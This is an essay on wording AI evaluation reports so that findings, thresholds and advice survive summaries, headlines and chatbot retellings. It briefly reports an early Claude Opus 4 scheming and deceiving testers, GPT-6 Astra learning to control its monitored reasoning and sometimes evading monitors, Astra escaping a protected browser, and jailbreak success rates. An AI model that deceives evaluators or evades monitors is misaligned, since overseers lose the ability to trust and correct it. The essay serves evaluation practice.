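"Cannot rule out" is too vague to describe a probability, but it is quite precise as a trigger for action, because it means the company will act unless it can show the capability is absent. An author who uses the phrase should state the action in the next sentence, as OpenAI did with a list of steps. Readers who see the phrase alone may take it as an admission that the model has the capability, or as legal caution.

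The phrase also exposed a gap in OpenAI's rule. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached Critical. The halt applied if OpenAI had to show that the capability was absent, but not if someone had to show that it was present. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

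By September the evidence about capability was much stronger. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

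The decision then depended on the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", and gave some of its reasons. When testers used tricks to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't say in the post what rate would have been too low. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitoring and restrictions on risky accounts, so the true risk could be far smaller, but readers can't calculate it from the post.

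OpenAI deserves credit for also publishing unfavorable evidence. The safety overview reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers pushed it to. The overview doesn't give a level of evasion that would have stopped the release.

The Axios headline *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) rightly includes the restriction. "OpenAI releases model with Critical cyber capability" would omit the condition readers need to understand the decision. The restricted release also shows why a capability finding shouldn't lead straight to "release" or "withhold". OpenAI could offer different functions to different users, just as the benefits agency can let Model A approve claims but not refuse them.

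### A threshold can hide a serious finding

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a different wording problem. It states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but also that Anthropic judges that the model has not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

Both statements can be true, because a model might save a skilled team months of work on a known weapon without enabling the team to create a new one. The first statement also describes the model with its safeguards removed, and ordinary customers don't use that version. But a journalist could make the release look reckless by quoting only the first statement, or make the model look harmless by quoting only "threshold not crossed".

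An author can prevent both misreadings by keeping the finding, the threshold and the action together. A sentence for an invented model might read:

> Without safeguards, the model significantly helps skilled teams with known weapons. We judge that it does not meet our threshold for novel weapons, because it failed at two steps we consider essential. We are including safeguards in the release because the model helps with known weapons.

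A reader can now ask whether the two steps really are essential. "Below the threshold" would have invited no question at all.

### Reports that leave out the reasoning

Critics have argued since at least 2025 that companies publish dangerous-capability results and safety conclusions without explaining how one leads to the other. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its High threshold. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four knowledge and troubleshooting tests OpenAI reported, but OpenAI didn't explain what result would have put the model over the threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, citing six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison.

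These conclusions may still have been right. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5, didn't clearly help novices finish the laboratory work, however well they did on written tests. A company could reasonably argue that answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. The complaint is that the reports didn't include this argument, so outsiders couldn't check it.

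Bowen and colleagues also found that most companies reported testing either what a model could do before safeguards were added or how it behaved with them, although a release decision needs both.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard in response. STREAM has 28 criteria, which the researchers refined after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Many are about how the test worked, such as the number of questions and the qualifications of any human experts. The ones that matter most for a decision ask the author to report:

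- which scores would be strong evidence that the dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator chose them before the test
- what the company concluded about the risk, what it did as a result, and which evidence mattered most
- what result would have changed that conclusion
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release
- any important disagreements about what the results meant

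The standard includes example answers. In one, an invented company registers in advance that a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because even science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score is only weak evidence of that ability, and more tests would be needed. A test can therefore be good at ruling out a danger but poor at confirming one, which a reader could not learn from "the model scored 63%" alone.

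Another model answer is a complete rule for moving an invented model into a higher risk category. The company has to do so if at least three of five conditions hold:

1. The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
2. It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
3. Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
4. Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
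5. More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs the strictest protections.

The numbers are only illustrations, but the second condition shows how a measure that looks reasonable can fail. In the biology trial, 6.6% of the internet group finished the core tasks. Even if language models multiplied that rate by 2.62, the top of the interval, it would rise by only 11 percentage points, to about 17%. The trial's result therefore falls well short of a 30-point threshold, although it can't rule out a doubling. When nearly everyone fails a task, whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to measure the increase in successes in percentage points or as a multiple.

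If details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM asks companies to share them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and to include that body's statement in the report. This seems a sensible compromise, though readers then have to trust the independent body.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every criterion with a bad test and an unsound conclusion, as long as it described both fully. The first version also applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. STREAM would still have helped readers of the o3 report, because OpenAI would have had to state what evidence could change its conclusion.

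### When an evaluator gives advice

Sometimes an evaluator also tells the developer what to do. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic and found that it schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally." Anthropic trained the model further and that May released a later version in which it believed it had largely dealt with the problem. It included Apollo's advice in the system card.

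The advice was well worded in most respects. Apollo took responsibility for it, gave its reason and made clear that it covered use inside Anthropic as well as public release. But the advice applied only to one early version. Repeating it as "Apollo advised against releasing Claude Opus 4" omits that detail and makes it sound as if Anthropic released the model Apollo had warned about. Apollo also didn't say in its advice how low the rate of deception would have to be for it to change its recommendation, so readers couldn't use the advice to judge the later version.

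Evaluators have good reasons to give explicit advice. They have read the model's output and may understand how bad a failure was better than anyone who sees only the failure rate. A developer that wants to release a model can easily give too little weight to a table of results, but it has to answer published advice or be seen to ignore it. Readers will also try to infer the evaluator's opinion from the report, and stating it saves them from guessing wrong.

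The main argument against explicit advice is that an evaluator usually knows about only part of the decision. Apollo tested for deception, and such a test can't show whether a model is safe in other ways or what customers would lose without it. Evaluators may also depend on developers for access and money. Developers could stop inviting an evaluator that often advises against release, so readers have reason to discount advice in favour of release. Stating that a report makes no recommendation avoids these problems, but it would be a strange response when a model has just tried to deceive its testers.

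Advice against deployment generally needs fewer premises than advice in favour, because one unacceptable risk is enough to justify holding a model back, while releasing it requires every serious risk to be acceptable. An evaluator who tested for a single danger can therefore sometimes advise against deployment but can hardly ever recommend it. The difference is smaller for useful systems, because not deploying one also hurts people. If the benefits agency rejects a model that would have made fewer wrongful refusals, some families will go without money they would otherwise have received.

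The evaluator of Model A could use this asymmetry by limiting its advice to what it tested:

> We advise the agency not to let Model A (version of 3 March 2026) refuse claims without a caseworker's check. It wrongly refused 60 of 1,000 claims, twice as many as caseworkers did, and we consider that unacceptable when a refusal can leave a family without rent money. We would withdraw this advice if a later version wrongly refused no more than 30 claims in the same kind of test.

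This advice specifies the version, the use, the value judgement and the result after which it would no longer apply. It doesn't cover using the model to approve claims, so the agency remains free to do that. The evaluator should state that it has given no advice on this use, because readers who have seen it object to one use may assume it approves of another that it doesn't mention.

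## Write for summaries, headlines and language models

Many people who hear about the benefits test will never read the evaluator's report. A press officer may shorten it for journalists, a journalist may shorten the press release, and an official may ask a chatbot for the main points. Any of these summaries can omit a limit the evaluator included or add advice the evaluator left out.

| Version | Text | What changed |
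|---|---|---|
| Report | In April 2026, Model A (version of 3 March 2026) matched the answer key on 920 of 1,000 claims from 2025, and caseworkers matched it on 900. The model wrongly refused 60 claims and caseworkers 30. | |
| Abstract | Model A decided 92% of 1,000 past claims correctly, compared with 90% for caseworkers. | The wrongful refusals are missing |
| Press release | AI is more accurate than caseworkers at deciding benefit claims and could help agencies clear their backlogs. | One model has become "AI", the past tense has become the present, and there is a hint that agencies should use it |
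| Headline | Let AI decide benefit claims, test suggests | The finding has become a recommendation |

This chain is invented. Most research on how findings change when people shorten them comes from medicine and science, not AI evaluation.

### Stronger advice in press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. They graded the advice in each text on four levels, from none to explicit advice to the public. In 213 cases, at least one of the texts contained advice. In 85 of those (40%, 95% confidence interval 33% to 46%), the press release contained more direct or explicit advice than the article. Those 85 were about 18% of all the press releases.

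Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. This time the figure for advice was 51%, based on 74 cases. The two studies got different results for the news stories that followed. The table shows how many of those stories went further than the journal article, depending on whether the press release had already done so.

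| | Press release went further | Press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, press releases from 2011 | 58% | 17% |
| Advice, press releases from 2014–15 | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims, press releases from 2011 | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims, press releases from 2014–15 | 82% | 16% |

In both studies, overstated causal claims in the news closely followed those in press releases. The first study found the same link for advice but the second did not, perhaps because stronger advice isn't always an exaggeration. For example, if a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer may sensibly add a warning not to eat too much of it. Bratton and colleagues, who give this example, would count the warning as stronger advice than the journal article contained.

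Careful wording doesn't seem to lose a press release much news coverage. In both studies, press releases with stronger advice were slightly more likely to lead to a news story, but the differences could be due to chance. Sumner and colleagues also found no sign that caveats reduced coverage, although few press releases had any. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. None of these studies compared two versions of the same press release, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

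### From studies to guidelines

Experts who write recommendations professionally also sometimes go further than their sources. In *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026) rated how strongly sentences in diabetes guidelines claimed that one thing causes another. Of the 300 statements about evidence they sampled, 114 made a causal claim. In 31 of those (27%), the claim was stronger than in any of the studies the guideline cited for it.

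They then checked 83 recommendations against the statements meant to support them. In 29 cases (35%), the recommendation depended on a stronger causal claim than any in those statements. For instance, one guideline recommends that doctors consider motivational interviewing to change patients' behaviour. The strongest supporting statement the researchers found is only that patients' motivation depends partly on how likely and how serious they think an illness is, not that the interviews work.

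Gaps of this kind were much rarer in the original studies, appearing in 3 of 38 recommendations in abstracts and 7 of 72 in main texts. The people who ran a study may be more careful about its limits than the people who use it later. But several weak studies can together justify a stronger claim than any one of them, and the researchers' sentence-by-sentence ratings couldn't account for this. The researchers also looked only at non-drug treatments, where the evidence is more open to bias.

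These guidelines all rate the quality of their evidence and the strength of their recommendations, so a separate recommendations section doesn't by itself stop advice from going beyond the evidence. If the benefits board writes that section from the evaluator's abstract, the evaluator should ask to see the draft before publication.

### Summaries by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes:

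- from a statement about particular people or a stated quantity to a generic claim
- from the past tense to the present
- from describing a result to recommending an action

They called a conclusion "generalized" if it was generic, in the present tense or action-guiding. Of 100 medical journal abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The models' summaries of those abstracts usually contained more generalized conclusions. The right-hand column shows the results when the researchers asked the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

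| Model | Summaries with a generalized conclusion, simple request | With a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

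The request for accuracy backfired with every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reason is unknown. A setting that makes the output less random worked better, cutting the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, but ordinary chatbot users often can't change it.

The researchers also compared three of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have generalized more often than they did.

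A draft of Peters and Chin-Yee's paper breaks down the results for the four older models by type of change. Each range below covers the models and requests they tested on 200 abstracts.

| Change | Share of summaries | Share with the reverse change |
|---|---|---|
| To a generic claim | 6.5–26.5% | 3–10% |
| To the present tense | 5–23.5% | 1–8.5% |
| To recommending an action | 0.5–5% | About 2–5% |

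The models therefore rarely turned a description into advice, and they removed advice about as often as they added it. (The draft labels the two advice rows inconsistently for one type of request, but both readings give nearly the same ranges.) There is no such breakdown for the six newer models, which included the worst overgeneralizers. At least one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did add advice. When an abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for certain heart patients, the model wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

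The more common changes may still bring a reader closer to a recommendation. One trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo for 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". This description omits the dose and the 26-week period, which a doctor would need to know before prescribing the drug, though it doesn't recommend prescribing it.

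The study treats the original text as the standard, so it counts a broader conclusion as an error even if other evidence would justify it. Its models are also old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026.

### What newer models do

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) ran the closest test of newer systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They asked seven systems to research questions and write reports with citations. An automated procedure then picked out each report's main conclusions, searched the cited documents for evidence for and against them, and rated how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion was materially overstated. The ranges cover four sets of questions.

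| System | Conclusions materially overstated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| QUEST | 55–73% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The task is harder than summarising one report, and the procedure doesn't separate advice from other overstatement, so these figures can't show whether models have improved since 2025. But they suggest that an evaluator shouldn't rely on readers choosing a model that avoids overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but here both GPT-5.6 models overstated less than both Claude models.

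A model can also overstate a finding even if it judges that finding correctly when asked directly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. Astra correctly judged that 98% of them had not been studied before, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this clearly. The share rose to 95% when Zyskind had the model judge the question and check each cited paper separately, then built a fixed answer from the results. An official who wants to know whether a report recommends deployment should therefore ask the chatbot directly, since a general summary may not make it clear.

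### Language models react to wording too

An agency may also use a model to sort news or compare suppliers' reports, and the wording can then affect the model's judgement before anyone reads the text. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, gave four Chinese models different headlines for the same events. Emotional wording with an approximate number raised the models' ratings of an event's seriousness by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale, while positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points.

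Adding the body of the article reduced the effect on seriousness by 54% to 80%, depending on the model, but some of the effect remained in all four models. The study gives no margins of error for the individual comparisons, and several headlines changed more than one thing at once. Still, giving a model the full report takes little extra time or money, so there is no good reason to have it judge a headline alone.

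More information helped less reliably in an experiment on gains and losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between a safe option and a gamble. In one scenario, they described the safe option either as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or as 400 people dying for certain. Before choosing, the models could read up to four short cards about the options.

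| Model | Gap between gain and loss wording, no cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 points | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The gap is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. With two cards, it shrank in every model, but with four, GPT-4o-mini's gap rose above its starting value. The cards mostly favoured the safe option, and adding them also changed the prompt's format, so the extra information may not explain all of the improvement.

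All six models answered without a separate reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who compared 20 models and found that gain and loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models in the configurations tested. This is encouraging because many of the newest models can reason before they answer. But the comparison concerned choices between gambles, and a company may switch reasoning off to save money.

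They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that is closer to a deployment recommendation. Seven models gave advice on high-stakes questions in which the same probability was framed as a gain or as a loss. The type of recommendation changed in about a third of the matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals. An agency that asks a model whether to adopt Model A could check for this by asking once with "920 correct" and once with "80 wrong". If the advice changes, the agency shouldn't rely on it.

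Wording can have very large effects when a model has little other information. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of the same voting game. Option B protected everyone if enough players chose it, but could be fatal if too few did. The models chose it in 4.3% of trials when the description stressed the individual's survival, and in 68.8% when it stressed the group's. An evaluation report contains much more information than a game described in a few sentences, so these figures are weak evidence of how a model would read a report.

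### How METR chose a title

Evaluators usually write the first short version themselves. In a 2025 post, METR explains how it did this for a trial in which experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. It considered three titles for the main graph:

- the title of the paper, which described the study without giving the result
- "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which gave the finding METR was surest of, since developers had wrongly expected the tools to save time
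- "AI Slows Down Developers", which gave the most surprising finding but was easier to overgeneralize

A title without a result lets readers draw their own conclusions, but METR expected many people to see only the graph and invent a worse summary than its own. Emphasising the developers' mistaken expectations would have been safer, but would have played down a real result. METR was aware of its own bias here, because many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and the slowdown seemed to suggest otherwise. It started with "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as it could to the title and subtitle, such as the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of people and tasks.

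METR had reason to do this because readers had misunderstood an earlier result. When it published a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, many people thought the trend covered all tasks, although METR had tested software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed the limitation at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post.

The policy is sensible, but "AI Slows Down Developers" is a poor starting point because it is a generic claim in the present tense, which Peters and Chin-Yee class as broader than a past-tense claim about the people studied. "AI slowed down these developers", which also appears in METR's post, is one word longer and remains true without the subtitle.

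### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A summary or headline sometimes has room for only one number when the evaluator has two. For example, on 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

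OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits only the higher score. The technology site The Next Web ran the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". The headline corrects the impression that the model reached 99.9% unaided, but it overstates the harness's role, because a harness can't solve puzzles without a model.

Which number is more useful depends on the decision. Someone comparing Astra with other models needs the 62.7%, which the Foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. A company that would use Astra with OpenAI's tools may learn more from the 99.9%, although its work probably doesn't resemble the puzzles. A headline could give both: "GPT-6 Astra scores 63% on ARC-AGI-3, or 99.9% with OpenAI's context tools".

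The test's name includes "AGI", which stands for artificial general intelligence, so a reader who sees "99.9%" beside it may think OpenAI has nearly built AGI. The Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. An author who reports the score in a summary should describe the test as a set of puzzles, because readers may see only the summary.

### Write a summary that survives cutting

The evaluator of the benefits model can follow METR's example and write the headline, the single sentence and the paragraph before anyone else does. Each should contain the limit that matters most to the decision, which here is the number of wrongful refusals. A limit in a separate sentence is easy to drop. This summary has that weakness:

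> Model A decided 92% of past claims correctly, compared with 90% for caseworkers. However, it wrongly refused twice as many.

If a journalist keeps only the first sentence, the model simply looks better. The evaluator could instead build the comparison out of the two kinds of mistake:

> On 1,000 past claims, Model A wrongly refused 60 and wrongly approved 20, while caseworkers wrongly refused 30 and wrongly approved 70.

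Deleting the end of this wording cannot turn it into "Model A beats caseworkers", because that would delete the comparison too. The matching headline is "Model A wrongly refused more past claims than caseworkers but wrongly approved fewer". Cutting that headline after "caseworkers" makes the model look worse than it was, and if approvals came first, a similar cut would make it look better. The evaluator has to choose which result to put first, and should start with refusals if its advice is about refusals.

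The report also needs a short version of its advice, because otherwise someone else will write one. For example, "We advise against letting Model A refuse claims unchecked, and give no advice on approvals" is 15 words. Before publishing, the evaluator can delete the last sentence of each summary, then the last clause, and see whether what remains is still fair. It can also ask a few common chatbots to summarize the report and check whether they leave out any of its stated limits. These steps follow from the evidence on how summaries go wrong, but nobody has shown that they change what journalists or officials write.

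### Lock the claims before a model writes

An evaluator that uses a language model to draft its report can limit what the model can change. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called claim-locked reporting. Software first turns the statistical results into a list of permitted claims. Each entry records where the claim comes from, its numbers, its direction (such as "higher" or "lower") and how strongly the report may state it. A second step checks each entry for known risks and can weaken its wording or forbid it, but never strengthen it. The software then prints the numbers itself, and the language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

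An entry for the benefits test might look like this:

| Field | Locked entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Test log, April 2026, Model A (version of 3 March 2026) |
| Numbers | Wrongful refusals 60 and 30, wrongful approvals 20 and 70, out of 1,000 |
| Direction | More wrongful refusals than caseworkers, fewer wrongful approvals |
| Permitted strength | "On these claims, the model wrongly refused more" |
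| Forbidden | "AI is better than caseworkers", "agencies should use" |

Fan and colleagues tested the method on reports of brain scans and clinical trials. For the brain scans, they measured how much the numbers in a report overlapped when a model wrote it again from the same results. The overlap was 32.3% when the model wrote freely, 61.1% when it chose numbers to fill a template, and 98.5% with locked claims. For the clinical trials, people checked 120 reports per method for reversed results, such as a decrease reported as an increase. They found reversals in 14 reports when the model wrote freely, 17 with the template, and none with locked claims.

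The overlap is high partly because software that copies numbers from a list copies the same ones each time. A locked report can also be wrong every time if the analysis behind it is wrong. The trials all had a clear increase or decrease, so the test doesn't cover results such as "no significant difference", which are common in evaluations and easy to misstate. Nobody has tried the method on an AI evaluation report.

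The lock also works only inside the evaluator's own system. If an official pastes the finished report into another chatbot, that chatbot won't have the list of forbidden phrases when it writes a summary. The evaluator can print the locked entries on the first page so the official can check the summary against them.

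## Test the draft on readers

An evaluator who has written the report carefully still doesn't know how the benefits agency's managers will read it. The evaluator can find out by showing a draft to similar readers and asking what they would recommend.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the wording of a capability finding and then asks readers whether to deploy the model, though one may exist in a field that AI researchers rarely follow. The closest evidence so far comes from two experiments in which people read about an AI system and then made a recommendation or a choice. Both experiments changed the content or format of what people read as well as its wording.

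### A short card or a long report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a card that summarises an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy. They recruited 235 people in the United States, of whom 65 were AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public.

Each participant read the card for one invented system and a longer report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, while members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system.

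Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document a participant had read, scored each email from 1 to 5 for how well it used the information to justify a recommendation.

| Readers | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
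| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

These are large improvements, from 2.12 to 3.33 on average. But an email needed several risks and safeguards to score well, and the card listed each risk beside its safeguards, so card readers may have found them easier to copy. Bogucka and colleagues also don't report how many people recommended the systems after each document, so the study can't show whether the card made anyone more willing to deploy them.

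It does provide weak evidence that format preference and recommendation are connected. The odds of preferring the card were about 42% lower among people who rejected a system than among those who recommended it. Perhaps people arguing against a system wanted more detail, but the researchers didn't test this.

One developer complained that the long report "didn't advise in any direction". Some readers evidently look for advice in a document that only describes a system. A report's length may also affect how readers respond. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one. A test of wording should therefore keep its versions about the same length.

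### A choice between two similar models

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, came closer to measuring a deployment decision. They compared the risk sections of ordinary model cards with risk reports drafted by the RiskRAG software. The software collects risks from the documentation of similar models and from records of past AI failures, then uses a language model to adapt them to the model in question.

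The participants were 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for a media company, once for describing photographs and once for transcribing speech. In each round, they picked a model based on short descriptions. They then read about a past failure of a similar system, along with risk reports on both models, and could change their choice. Everyone used RiskRAG's reports in one round and the ordinary risk sections in the other.

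After reading RiskRAG's reports, 82% of developers and 70% of designers changed their choice, compared with 76% and 62% after reading the ordinary sections. The differences amount to about two developers and three designers, and the researchers report no statistical test of them. Media professionals didn't change their choices more often with RiskRAG. Most people changed their minds with either kind of report, perhaps because everyone had read about a failure and was then invited to reconsider.

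Rao and colleagues conclude that RiskRAG made people more careful. Developers and designers did explain their choices significantly better with it, and media professionals slightly better. The changes in confidence are weaker evidence, because developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of report, and the extra fall with RiskRAG wasn't statistically significant.

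The researchers deliberately chose models of similar quality, so neither was the right choice and a change of mind wasn't necessarily an improvement. Participants also couldn't reject both models. RiskRAG's reports differed from the ordinary ones in much more than wording, since they added a colour-coded chart, safeguards and different risks. One RiskRAG draft warned that a model might create misleading images, although that model could only read images.

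The wording of a task can hide what readers would recommend. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers asked 50 developers to write to a manager "asking for approval to use this model". The emails therefore couldn't show whether the developers would have recommended the model, however well they understood the risks.

### When a recommendation is wrong

A test of wording needs a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave the person enough information to work out the best decision. They ask whether a perfectly rational reader who understood everything on the page could have found it.

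One of their examples is about booking a flight that might be delayed. The person's score depends on the choice and on what happens.

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If *q* is the probability of a delay, the expected score is 0.5 − 1.5*q* for booking and −0.5 + 1.3*q* for not booking, so booking is better when *q* is below about 36%. A traveller who knows these scores and reads that the chance of delay is 20% should book, and that decision is still right if the flight turns out to be late. If the researchers don't reveal the scores or give any way to estimate the chance of delay, they can't call either choice wrong.

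Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of people making decisions with AI help. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. Twenty-five didn't, and 4 were too unclear to judge. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, so practice may have improved since.

The same problem arises with the benefits model. A manager who recommends it knowing only its accuracy may be making a bad choice for the agency, but researchers can't attribute it to how he read the report.

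This standard doesn't rule out simpler experiments. Researchers could show managers an ordinary report without any costs and find that one wording leads more of them to recommend deployment. They would know that the wording changed the managers' recommendations, but not whether it improved them.

### How to run the test

The evaluator could compare two drafts that differ only in their opening sentence:

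> AI is more accurate than caseworkers at deciding benefit claims.

> Model A decided 920 of 1,000 past claims correctly, and caseworkers 900.

Everything below that sentence should be identical in both drafts, including the counts of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Otherwise, the test would compare different information as well as different wording. Each reader should see only one draft, because a reader who saw both would notice what had changed, and a computer should assign the drafts at random.

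The drafts also have to meet the condition set by Hullman and colleagues.

| What readers need to know | What the drafts could tell them |
|---|---|
| Their options | Let Model A decide all claims, or leave them all to caseworkers |
| What will happen next year | Both will make the same kinds of mistake at the same rates as in the test |
| How to compare the options | Choose the one that does less total harm, using the harm stated for each kind of mistake |
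| Whether anything else matters | The law allows both options, and they cost the same to run |

The evaluator should then change the stated harm and leave Model A's results alone. This gives three cases.

| Harm of a wrongful refusal | Model A's total per 1,000 claims | Caseworkers' total | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a wrongful approval | 80 | 100 | Use Model A |
| 10 times a wrongful approval | 620 | 370 | Keep the caseworkers |
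| Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | The report doesn't settle it |

Morabito and colleagues similarly varied a model's description independently of the model. Here, pairing each opening sentence with each case would show whether the wording helps readers respond to the costs or just pushes them towards one answer.

Suppose the experiment also included a third opening, and these were the results in the two cases where the harms are stated. The numbers are invented.

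| Opening | Recommend Model A when it does less harm | Recommend Model A when it does more harm | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Makes readers cautious | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Helps readers use the costs | 80% | 40% | 70% |

The cautious opening raised right decisions from 40% to 55% in the case where Model A does more harm, but lowered them by as much in the other case. If the evaluator had tested only the first case, the opening would have looked like a success. An agency that adopted it would avoid some bad models but miss just as many good ones.

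Each reader should answer these questions, in this order:

1. Should the agency let Model A decide claims next year, or leave them to caseworkers?
2. Does the report contain enough information to tell which option would do less harm? If not, what is missing?
3. How many valid claims did Model A wrongly refuse?
4. Does the report itself recommend using Model A?

Readers give their recommendation first because the other questions could alert them to something they had missed. The question about missing information has a right answer in every case, so a reader who always asks for more evidence will be wrong when the harms are stated. When they aren't stated, the evaluator shouldn't score the recommendation.

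The last two questions help explain readers' mistakes. A reader who thinks Model A wrongly refused 20 claims has misread the results. A reader who knows the number is 60 but still chooses Model A in the 10-to-1 case has understood the results but failed to use the costs. Clearer counts might help the first reader, while the second might need to see the two totals side by side.

An evaluator who pays a bonus for good answers should give it to readers who choose the option with less stated harm, and should judge answers by the same rule in the analysis. Hullman and colleagues found that 25 of the 39 studies paid people under one rule and analysed their decisions under another. Participants in such a study can do what the researchers reward and still seem to have made a mistake.

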